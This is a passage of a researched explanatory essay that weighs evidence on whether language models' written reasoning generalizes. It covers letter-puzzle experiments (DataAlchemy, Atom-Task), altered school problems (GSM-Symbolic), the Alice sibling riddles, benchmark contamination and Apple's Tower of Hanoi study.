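In that model's training data, the operation after a shift was always a rotation, so the model could ignore the second label in those cases and still get every training example right. It needed the second label only after a rotation, when either operation could come next. The model seems to have learned to follow the second label except after a shift, even though always following it is a simpler rule that fits the same data.

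The few correct answers may be accidents. Shifting and rotating give the same result for a string like ANAN, which becomes NANA either way. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on "shift, rotate" and tested it on "rotate, shift". All of its final answers were correct, but none of its written steps were. It had applied the operations in the order used in training, which gives the same result for these two operations. The version of the paper published in July 2026 adds a third operation for which the order does matter. Models trained on rotation and the new operation in one order got no answers right when tested on the other order. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs got about 10% of answers right on the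 fourth.

The other zeros in the table are less surprising. If every training puzzle is labeled "shift, rotate", then "follow the labels" and "always shift, then rotate" fit the data equally well, so a model can learn to ignore the labels. Given HUSP and two shifts, a model trained this way wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but followed it with the label for a rotation, which wasn't in the prompt.

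The length test has the same problem. When every string has four letters, "move the first letter to the end" and "move the first letter to fourth place" give the same result. One model answered a five-letter puzzle with TYYV when the correct string was TYYDV. Models did better on new lengths after Zhao and colleagues grouped and cut the training text to include a range of lengths.

Zhao and colleagues also tested changes of format, such as inserting meaningless tokens or deleting part of the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as the changes became more frequent. However, deleting one of the two labels also turns a two-operation puzzle into a one-operation puzzle, so this test partly repeats the test that varied the number of steps.

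### Nine steps from practice on three

Atom-Task uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained open language model with four billion parameters. In the version with written reasoning, the model writes a line for each step that lists the operations still to do, the current string, the new string and the operations left after that step.

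The three training sets each contained about 5,000 steps in total. One had 5,000 single steps, another had about 1,660 chains of three steps, and the third mixed chains of three and five steps, with at most two different operations in each five-step chain. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, each tested on 500 puzzles per length.

| Training set | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
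|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three- and five-step chains | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Single steps | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Three-step chains | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Three- and five-step chains | No | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

There are almost two million possible sequences of nine operations, so the model trained on three-step chains cannot have memorized an answer pattern for each. A model trained the same way but without written steps solved three quarters of the three-step puzzles and almost none of the longest ones.

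Training on single steps alone was much less useful. The single-step model solved 92% of three-step chains. If its steps had been as reliable in longer chains, it would have solved 77% of nine-step chains, but it solved only 22%. The model trained on three-step chains also fell short of the same calculation, but by less, solving 79% rather than the predicted 98%. Individual steps therefore became less reliable in longer chains. This may be partly because duplication makes strings longer, which would make later steps harder. But both models were tested on the same puzzles, and the one trained on short chains lost far less accuracy. It had apparently learned something about continuing from its own previous line that single steps do not teach.

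### One operation that never appeared in a chain

The test closest to DataAlchemy's missing pair left one operation out of every multi-step chain in the training data but kept it in the single-step examples. For example, the model could be trained to reverse a string, but never before or after another operation. Liang and colleagues used 4,000 single steps, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains for this test.

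Accuracy on nine-step puzzles was 87% when the missing operation was reversal, 80% for rotation, 77% for deduplication, 71% for substitution and 67% for duplication. If the test chains draw the five operations evenly, about 87% of nine-step chains contain the missing one. A model that failed all of those could score at most 13%, so these models must usually have been able to use the missing operation in a chain. When reversal was missing and the model wrote no steps, accuracy on nine-step puzzles was under 6%.

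The content of the written steps also mattered. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter lines that left out the remaining operations and the current input. Averaged over the five missing operations, accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step puzzles, but by only about one point on three-step puzzles. The shorter lines still recorded the result of each step, so the model could in principle work out where it was by looking back through the text, but this evidently became harder as the chain grew. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs, especially for substitution. The loss is consistent with the grid-map results of Neuhaus and colleagues, where writing out the player's coordinates after each move helped a great deal.

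But a full written record is not enough. The written steps in DataAlchemy also contain the current string and the remaining operation, and its models still failed.

### Adding up the errors of single steps

Liang and colleagues prove that a model that is good enough at single steps must also be good at the whole chain. Suppose a task has T steps and the model writes k tokens in each. Let eᵢ be the model's average loss on step i in training, and let B be the largest loss it can receive on any token. (The proof uses a loss with an upper limit.) Let dᵢ measure the shift in step i, as the largest difference, for any model of the kind considered, between the loss on that step in training and the loss on it in the target task. Then:

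loss on the whole task ≤ (B · k / log 2) · Σ (eᵢ + dᵢ)

The sum runs over all T steps. If the target task just recombines familiar steps, every dᵢ is zero, and the bound depends only on how well the model performs each step.

The proof starts from the first wrong step in the chain. Before that step the model has written only correct states, so its loss on correct states is the relevant one. In a wrong step, the model must have given the correct choice a probability of one half or less for at least one token. That token has a loss of at least log 2, so the average loss over the step's k tokens is at least (log 2)/k. A model with a small average loss therefore cannot make many wrong steps. The chance of an error anywhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step, and if an error does occur, the final loss is at most B.

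In practice, one has to estimate eᵢ from training examples. With n examples of each step, estimation adds a term that scales as √(T/n), provided the complexity of the models is suitably limited. This term grows more slowly than T because the same model learns from the examples of all the steps. The sum of the losses can still grow in proportion to T, and Liang and colleagues construct a task on which the final error does so.

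The bound is loose. It is informative only when it is below B, the largest possible loss, and that requires the sum of all the eᵢ and dᵢ to be less than (log 2)/k. With ten tokens per step, the sum must be below 0.07, which over nine steps is an average of less than 0.008 per step.

The proof also assumes that each written state contains everything the next step needs, and that the training examples are independent. It covers supervised training on visible steps, but not reinforcement learning or methods that search through several possible answers. It does not account for the model correcting its mistakes. Most importantly, it assumes a low loss on each step, and does not show that training will achieve this on the states that arise in a long chain.

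Zhao and colleagues have a bound too, but theirs compares whole problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · Δ + sampling error

Δ is a distance between the training and test distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, the distributions do not overlap and Δ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 2B, but no loss can be larger than B, so the formula allows any result from perfect success to complete failure. In any case, an upper limit on error cannot prove that a model will fail. An earlier version of the paper also has a theorem that accuracy falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel, but the proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which is most of what the theorem is meant to show.

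So the two bounds do not conflict, and DataAlchemy's missing pair does not contradict the bound for single steps. The line "NNNQ, one shift to go" did occur in training, after a rotation of QNNN. If the model's input were only that line, the second step would be familiar and dᵢ would be zero. But the input also included the original prompt, with its two shifts, and the combination was new. The model's errors suggest that it was using the prompt. Software that showed the model only its latest line would remove this source of error, much as Mohsenvand's Sketchpad does for multiplication.

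### Size and pretraining

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke puts the original DataAlchemy model at about 600,000 parameters and doubts that results from it would carry over to models with one, ten or a hundred billion. He thinks a model of that size can learn to apply operations in sequence but may be too weak to break a sequence into its parts.

The later version of DataAlchemy answers much of this objection. Zhao and colleagues trained models of two designs from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and found the same pattern of failure in all of them. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) on the puzzles. Both were perfect on familiar pairs of operations. On a new combination of known operations, Llama got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. When puzzles used one or three operations instead of the two always used in training, neither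 model got more than 0.3% right.

Model size is unlikely to explain why the DataAlchemy and Atom-Task results disagree. The Qwen3 model that did well on Atom-Task has less than a third as many parameters as the Qwen3 model that failed on DataAlchemy. Pretraining on ordinary text cannot be the whole explanation either, since both models had it.

Pretraining may still have helped more with Atom-Task than with DataAlchemy. Atom-Task's operations have names such as "reverse" and "duplicate", whose meanings a language model learns in pretraining, while DataAlchemy's labels are arbitrary codes whose meanings it has to learn from the puzzles alone.

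The amount of fine-tuning also differed greatly. Zhao and colleagues ran 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats. Liang and colleagues' set of three-step chains had about 1,660 examples. Long training on one rigid format may have overwritten more general abilities that the larger Qwen model started with. Narrow fine-tuning also made one small model worse in the grid-map experiments. Testing the 14-billion-parameter model at several points during fine-tuning would show whether it could solve the new combinations early on and then lost the ability.

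### Which combinations the training data cover

The largest remaining difference is in the variety of the training data. In these tests, DataAlchemy's models were trained on at most three pairs of operations. Atom-Task has 25 ordered pairs, and 1,660 random three-step chains would almost certainly include each of them many times. The nine-step puzzles in the table of Atom-Task results are therefore new sequences built from pairs of neighbouring operations that already appeared in training.

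The idea of *coverage* makes this comparison more exact. If two fragments of input lead to the same result in every setting where the training data contain both, a system that works by pattern matching can treat them as interchangeable. An input is *covered* if swapping interchangeable fragments can turn a training example into it. Pattern matching cannot reliably find the answer for inputs that are not covered. Dziri and colleagues thought their multiplication models were recombining pieces of calculation, which are fragments of a similar kind.

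Shifting AAAD and rotating QNNN both give NNNQ. The DataAlchemy model that never saw two shifts together did see each of these steps followed by a rotation, and the result was NNQN both times. It could therefore have treated "AAAD, shifted" and "QNNN, rotated" as interchangeable. It had also seen QNNN rotated and then shifted, which gives AAAD. Replacing "QNNN, rotated" with "AAAD, shifted" in that example produces the missing puzzle, AAAD shifted twice, with the correct answer.

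The missing pair was therefore covered, but the evidence for the swap came from only one setting, a rotation in second place. With five operations, up to five different next steps can show that two routes to the same string are equivalent, and longer chains supply more. A model that kept a separate rule for every combination would also have much more to learn, so the general rule becomes easier to learn. This fits Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about length generalization, which also requires varied training data.

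By the same test, a model trained only on "shift, rotate" has no covered route to two shifts, and a model trained only on four-letter strings has no covered route to five-letter strings. Failures in those cases are weak evidence about the value of writing out steps, because the training data never showed what the labels meant or what a different length would change. The failure on the barely covered pair is better evidence because it shows that a model can write a complete, correct intermediate state and then not act on it.

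The best evidence on the other side is Atom-Task's test with one operation missing from all chains, because the pairs of neighbouring operations were new. The models could mostly use the missing operation, even though they had seen it on its own thousands of times less often than DataAlchemy's models had seen theirs. But they had also seen four other operations in every position, which may have taught them that they can apply whichever operation is next on the list to any string.

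No experiment in either paper changes only one of these factors. Training a small transformer from scratch on Atom-Task would separate the effects of variety and pretraining with fairly little compute. So would adding operations to DataAlchemy while keeping everything else fixed.

### Seventy examples and a repaired failure

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small amount of unseen data, about 0.015%, quickly repaired the failures on new combinations. If that is a share of all the four-letter strings for the new pair, it is roughly 70 examples. They call this a patch, arguing that it slightly enlarges the set of familiar inputs without fixing the lack of abstract reasoning.

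Seventy examples are too few to teach a model separate answers for all 456,976 strings, so to become accurate on the rest, the model must have connected the new pair of labels to operations it could already perform. This is learning in an ordinary sense. Similarly, CLIP needed relatively few drawings once it had learned useful features from photographs.

The model may still have learned only one more exception, that two shift labels mean two shifts, rather than the general rule that the second label decides the second operation. Accuracy on the repaired pair would be the same either way. To tell which it learned, a researcher would have to leave two combinations out of the initial training, fine-tune on one and test on the other. KataGo is a reason for caution, because training on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others.

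Other repairs to DataAlchemy look more like patches. Fine-tuning on new strings helped quickly when they closely resembled the test strings, but much less when three letters differed. To repair failures on puzzles with a new number of steps, Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the training data with such puzzles. Accuracy on these puzzles rose with their share of the data, but the models lost the ability to solve puzzles with the original number of steps once too few examples of those remained.

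In Atom-Task, replacing half of the practice steps with five-step chains raised accuracy on nine-step puzzles from 79% to 90%. No training chain was longer than five steps, and the five-step chains never used more than two different operations, so the improvement extended to lengths and combinations that the added examples did not contain.

### Following instructions and choosing an approach

Goedecke calls DataAlchemy's puzzles computation rather than reasoning, because they leave no room to switch approaches. The same is true of Atom-Task, where each line has only one correct next line and a model that writes a wrong one has had no practice in going back. By that argument, neither failure on DataAlchemy nor success on Atom-Task is evidence about how well a model chooses an approach.

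Even with an excellent plan, a model will go wrong if it writes "shift" in its notes and then rotates instead. A reasoning model might notice the mistake if it checked its work, but neither experiment tested that.

Goedecke also objects that the "mirage" paper holds models to an ideal that people do not meet, since people also rely on templates and do worse outside their own field. Zhao and colleagues report no human results. A person who had seen thousands of puzzles labelled only "shift, rotate", with no explanation, might well ignore the labels too. Someone who had learned both operations in both positions seems less likely to write "shift" and then rotate instead, but finding out would require a comparison with people trained on the same examples.

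## School problems with changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

Researchers cannot choose the training data of a commercial language model, as Zhao and colleagues did for their letter puzzles, so they often test one by altering problems it can already solve. They change the names, the numbers or some other detail that should not matter, keep the structure and difficulty the same, and measure how far accuracy moves. (Lengthening a puzzle breaks this condition because it makes the puzzle harder, while swapping the symbols in an abstract puzzle may not.)

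A drop in accuracy can mean the model had trained on the original problems. It can also mean that the model misread the new versions, or that it makes occasional mistakes on every version and happened to make more on the new ones.

### Templates made from school problems

GSM8K is a popular test of more than 8,000 school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It has been public since 2021, so its problems may well have entered the training data of later models. The Apple study *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates. One original problem has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. Its template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions that keep the answer a whole number.

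The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, most of them small open ones, and asked for step-by-step solutions. The table gives the accuracy of six models in percent.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 74 | 75 | 54 | 28 | 19 |
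| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79 | 68 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82 | 65 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 94 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 77 |

Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 6 to 8 points lower when the names and numbers were changed, while GPT-4o scored almost the same. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, with a gap of around 15 points between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

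The columns with one and two more clauses test something else, because those problems are harder. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, reducing the total to $18. The smaller models lost more accuracy with the second clause than with the first, and Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that these models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. But the second clause in this example requires checking a condition and calculating a percentage, so it may be harder than the first. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about equally well at every length.

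### How much spread chance would produce

An analysis from November 2024, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argues that the variation between sets should surprise nobody. If a model answers each of N problems correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is:

√( N · p · (1 − p) )

For Phi-3.5-mini, N is 100 and p is 0.82, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The actual figure was 3.4. Fifty draws from a bell curve typically span about four and a half standard deviations, so a gap of 15 points between the best and worst sets is about what we should expect.

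If Phi-3.5-mini had solved the same 82 templates every time and failed the other 18 every time, its score would have been the same on all 50 sets. Its scores varied, so it must often have solved one version of a template and failed another. The spread doesn't show why, since either arithmetic mistakes or a lack of reasoning would produce it.

The drop from the original problems is also less certain than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that it was statistically significant for nearly all the models, but their test treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. A score of 88 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. They acknowledge that a test allowing for this uncertainty would find no significant drops. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was above the middle of the range for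 the new versions, which suggests a real effect. However, all the models answered the same 100 problems, and many belong to the same few families, so they provide far fewer than 25 independent results.

Even a real drop may not come from contamination, because some templates use larger numbers than the original problems. The template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500, so it cannot generate the original problem, which has 62 toys. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. For Llama3-8B, the difference was under one percentage point. If other templates differ from their originals in the same way, arithmetic errors could explain much of Phi-3.5-mini's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that two other models, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium,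 add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Both findings may be right, since small models differ considerably in arithmetic ability.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses had much larger effects. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since size doesn't affect the count. o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

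Chance cannot explain GPT-4o's fall from 95% to 63%, and arithmetic errors are an unlikely cause because the models set up the wrong calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did call for subtraction. Before asking the question, they also showed the models eight solved versions of the problem without the remark. This did not help the better models, though some weaker ones improved considerably.

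A reader might reasonably assume that every detail in a school problem is there for a reason. The blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this objection in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the post. On all 945 usable problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in Apple's study. But many of the clauses were relevant. One, for example, stated that three of a basketball player's baskets had counted for two points instead of three. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the clauses and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too small a drop to distinguish from zero.

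This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses can produce a large drop, but weaker evidence that Apple's clauses were ambiguous. The checker was a language model, so it may have rejected the clauses that language models tend to misread, which are the ones that matter here. A second checker kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, although the drop disappeared with both. Having people label the clauses would be a better test.

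Some of the errors in Apple's published examples are hard to blame on ambiguous wording. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies whose listed prices add up to $291, and prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291 now, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins when the buyer plans to give some away. The models wrongly left out the donated items, though that mistake is easier to understand. Models in 2024 misread some clear problems, but nobody knows how much of the overall drop came from clear ones. The small drops in 2026 suggest that newer models rarely make this mistake when the clause is plainly irrelevant.

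### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler problem, which avoids most of these difficulties. Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has three, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, and the number of brothers does not matter.

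The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none larger than seven, and tested the models on each version at least 30 times. Most of the ordinary language models they tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, were right less than 40% of the time, and several were never right. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, a difference too large to be due to chance with 60 attempts at each.

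Three control problems began with the same facts about Alice and asked something easier.

| Question | Answer, with N brothers and M sisters | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing a sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Recognizing that Alice is a girl |

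Models that had failed on the original question did well on these controls, with little difference between versions. This rules out trouble with reading the numbers, adding them or recognizing Alice as a girl. The controls don't test whether a model can look at the family from the brother's side and count Alice among his sisters. But GPT-4 could evidently do that, since it was nearly always right on one version of the original question.

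On the versions where models did badly, their most common answer was wrong, so asking several times and taking the majority answer would not have helped. Scattered mistakes would not produce this pattern. The models seem to have had a method that worked for some numbers and not for others, a little like the letter-puzzle model that followed its second label only after a rotation. Nezhurina and colleagues do not explain why particular numbers were harder.

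Reasoning models did better but were still inconsistent. For these tests, the researchers replaced the siblings with male and female friends and added a sentence to remove ambiguity. DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a standard test of much harder mathematics. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model, got 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the question about friends. Across this problem and two longer ones, even the largest ordinary models averaged below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%, and their scores varied little between versions of each problem.

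These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not show how frontier models would do in late 2026. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. Failures on a handful of similar riddles can show that a model lacks a general method, but not how often this matters on other problems.

### What happens once a riddle is public

The question about Alice became public in May 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later, and it answered all four versions correctly almost every time. It did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy dropped sharply on a closely related problem about both Alice and Bob that the researchers had not yet published.

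Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem had entered the model's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on versions of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. Accuracy was also high when Bob replaced Alice, but it stayed poor on the problem that includes both Alice and Bob.

The experiment shows that contamination could explain Claude's results, but not that it did. One month is a short time for a new problem to get into a commercial model's training data, though similar riddles may have been online earlier. The Llama result is more useful as a warning about tests. Replacing Alice with Bob, or one small number with another, did not reveal that the model had practised this problem, but changing the problem's structure did. A high score on a template with new names and numbers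 is therefore weak evidence against contamination if the model may have trained on other versions of that template.

### Typing errors, rewording and written reasoning

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in existing tests without changing their meaning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on six multiple-choice tests.

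| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of its type on each test, averaged over the tests. The true losses are probably somewhat smaller, because a result can be the worst of several partly by chance.

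Rewording hardly affected any of these models except GPT-5. That counts against the idea that the models only recognize the exact wording of test questions they have seen. However, Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the new wordings and may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language. Typing errors hurt performance more, even for the largest models.

The study also separates hard questions from inconsistent answers. Let pᵢ be the share of the versions of question i that a model gets right. Then the variation in its results, scored as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has two parts:

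total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Variation in a model's results can come from differences between questions or between versions of the same question. A model that gets half the questions right in every version and the rest wrong in every version shows only the first kind, while one that gets every question right in half of its versions shows only the second. Differences between versions made up about half of the total variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version once, so these figures also include mistakes the model might have made without any change in wording.

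If Phi-3.5-mini's results on different templates were independent, the same formula and the spread between sets imply that roughly three quarters of the variation in its results on the school problems came from the names and numbers rather than the template. Larger numbers and arithmetic slips may account for some of that.

Romanou and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 cope with typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces. Reasoning could help by letting the model restate a garbled question before answering it. It made the model more accurate overall, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the average loss from the changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. If a model misreads the question, its reasoning can be valid from there on and still reach the wrong answer, as in the kiwi solutions.

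GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests, so the results do not show how well it performs when it reasons at length. Results from one model on multiple-choice questions also cannot establish how much reasoning helps in general.

### Right on most attempts, wrong on some

The newest of these tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026), put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. Some of the questions include images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four close variants each.

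The simplest measure is *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that are right. The five best models scored 96% to 98%. *Family pass⁴* is stricter because a model must be right across repeated attempts at every variant in a family. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A strict measure like this will always be lower than average accuracy, even for a model whose mistakes are random. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four out of four answers right 89% of the time and sixteen out of sixteen right 61% of the time. Occasional mistakes are enough to explain most or all of the drop to 85.8%. The drop still matters because someone who wants to automate a task with thousands of similar cases needs the model to be right on all of them, and an average of 97% can make the model seem much safer than it is.

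The researchers also counted how often a model got at least one answer right in a family. The five best models did so for every family, so there was no type of question they always failed. Their failures look more like unreliable execution than a missing procedure, unlike the results on Alice's brothers. The weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between this lenient measure and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

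Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs can reason correctly from the wrong number. So although the strict score is similar to those for the altered school problems, it mostly measures a different weakness.

The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. Each family grew from a seed question, which they kept only if five calibration models, given four attempts each, produced at least one wrong answer. This removed questions that all five models always got right, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general. Easy questions could still get through, because one wrong answer in 20 attempts was enough. A question that each calibration model gets right 97% of the time would be kept 46% of the time.

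### Training on many versions

If a model fails because it has practised only a few versions of a problem, training it on many more should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 school problems with one extra clause, made from 50 templates that they kept out of the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on other problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two.

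An experiment with one small model is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that scaling up training data will not improve reasoning. The 10,000 training problems came from 50 templates and had only about 50 structures, so the model practised a few kinds of calculation with many different numbers. The Llama model trained on the Alice problem saw only one structure. It learned to handle new numbers and a new name, but not the problem with both Alice and Bob. In both cases, the models could learn from their training that names and numbers change, but little about how the relations between them can change.

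The grid-map experiments used a more useful kind of variety, and training on several solutions to the same map helped. Similar training for school problems would vary which quantities depend on which, and include both relevant and irrelevant remarks about the same objects. If small kiwis were counted in one problem and thrown away in another, a model would have to use the wording of each question to get both right.

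Training on other kinds of reasoning can also help. Among models whose training was at least partly public, s1.1-32B did best on the question about friends, answering correctly 70% of the time. It is a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small set of written solutions unrelated to Alice. The Qwen model that got 0.3% was the same size and had also trained on written reasoning, so practice in writing out steps cannot be enough by itself. Nezhurina and colleagues do not identify what made the difference. Fine-tuning the same starting model on each of the two training sets, with everything else fixed, would show whether the solutions themselves caused it.

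## The Tower of Hanoi with more disks

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution much longer while the rules stay the same, whereas changing the names and numbers in a school problem doesn't affect its length.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The usual solution is recursive, meaning that it relies on the solution for a smaller stack. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the middle peg, move the largest to the third peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then:

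M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, which is also the minimum. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

A player can also find each move without thinking about the recursion. Starting with the first move, every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, going from the first to the second to the third and back to the first. With an odd number of disks, the direction is reversed. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. The hard part is doing this many times without a mistake. With ten disks, a player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect run, and needs about 99.99% accuracy per move for a 90% chance.

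### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Some of the team had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They published the paper in June 2025 and revised it that November.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | Move the stack to the third peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping, n checkers of each colour | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
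| River Crossing, n actors and their n agents | Get everyone across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Most of the experiments compared pairs of similar models, one trained to reason at length and one not. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The researchers also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Software checked every move, and a solution did not have to be the shortest.

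On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both versions scored close to zero on large ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but only up to about the size at which accuracy collapsed. On larger puzzles they wrote less, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, much of the extra reasoning was wasted. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the two-disk puzzle in three moves and then went over the same solution six more times.

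Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the algorithm, and the same happened with Checker Jumping. The researchers found this surprising because devising a solution should take more work than carrying one out. The Checker Jumping result is less surprising, because the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, without indicating which move is right. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so the models' failure to benefit from it is good evidence that something other than not knowing the method caused their errors.

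### Output limits and impossible crossings

Alex Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. By his own account, the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The paper objects that the models may have run out of room to write their answers. It estimates about ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The objection is valid for tests with more than 12 disks, which the revised Apple paper leaves out.

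A limit on output length does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this in a corrected version of his reply and argues instead that models cut long answers short. He cites an output that includes a statement about stopping to keep the list from getting too long. Some answers may have ended that way. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 100 with ten disks and around 40 or 50 with eight. A model that only stopped early would have given a correct but incomplete list.

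Lawsen's objection about River Crossing is stronger. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across without breaking the rule, yet Apple tested such cases and counted them as failures. The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues answer that this doesn't change their main finding, because most models already failed with three pairs.

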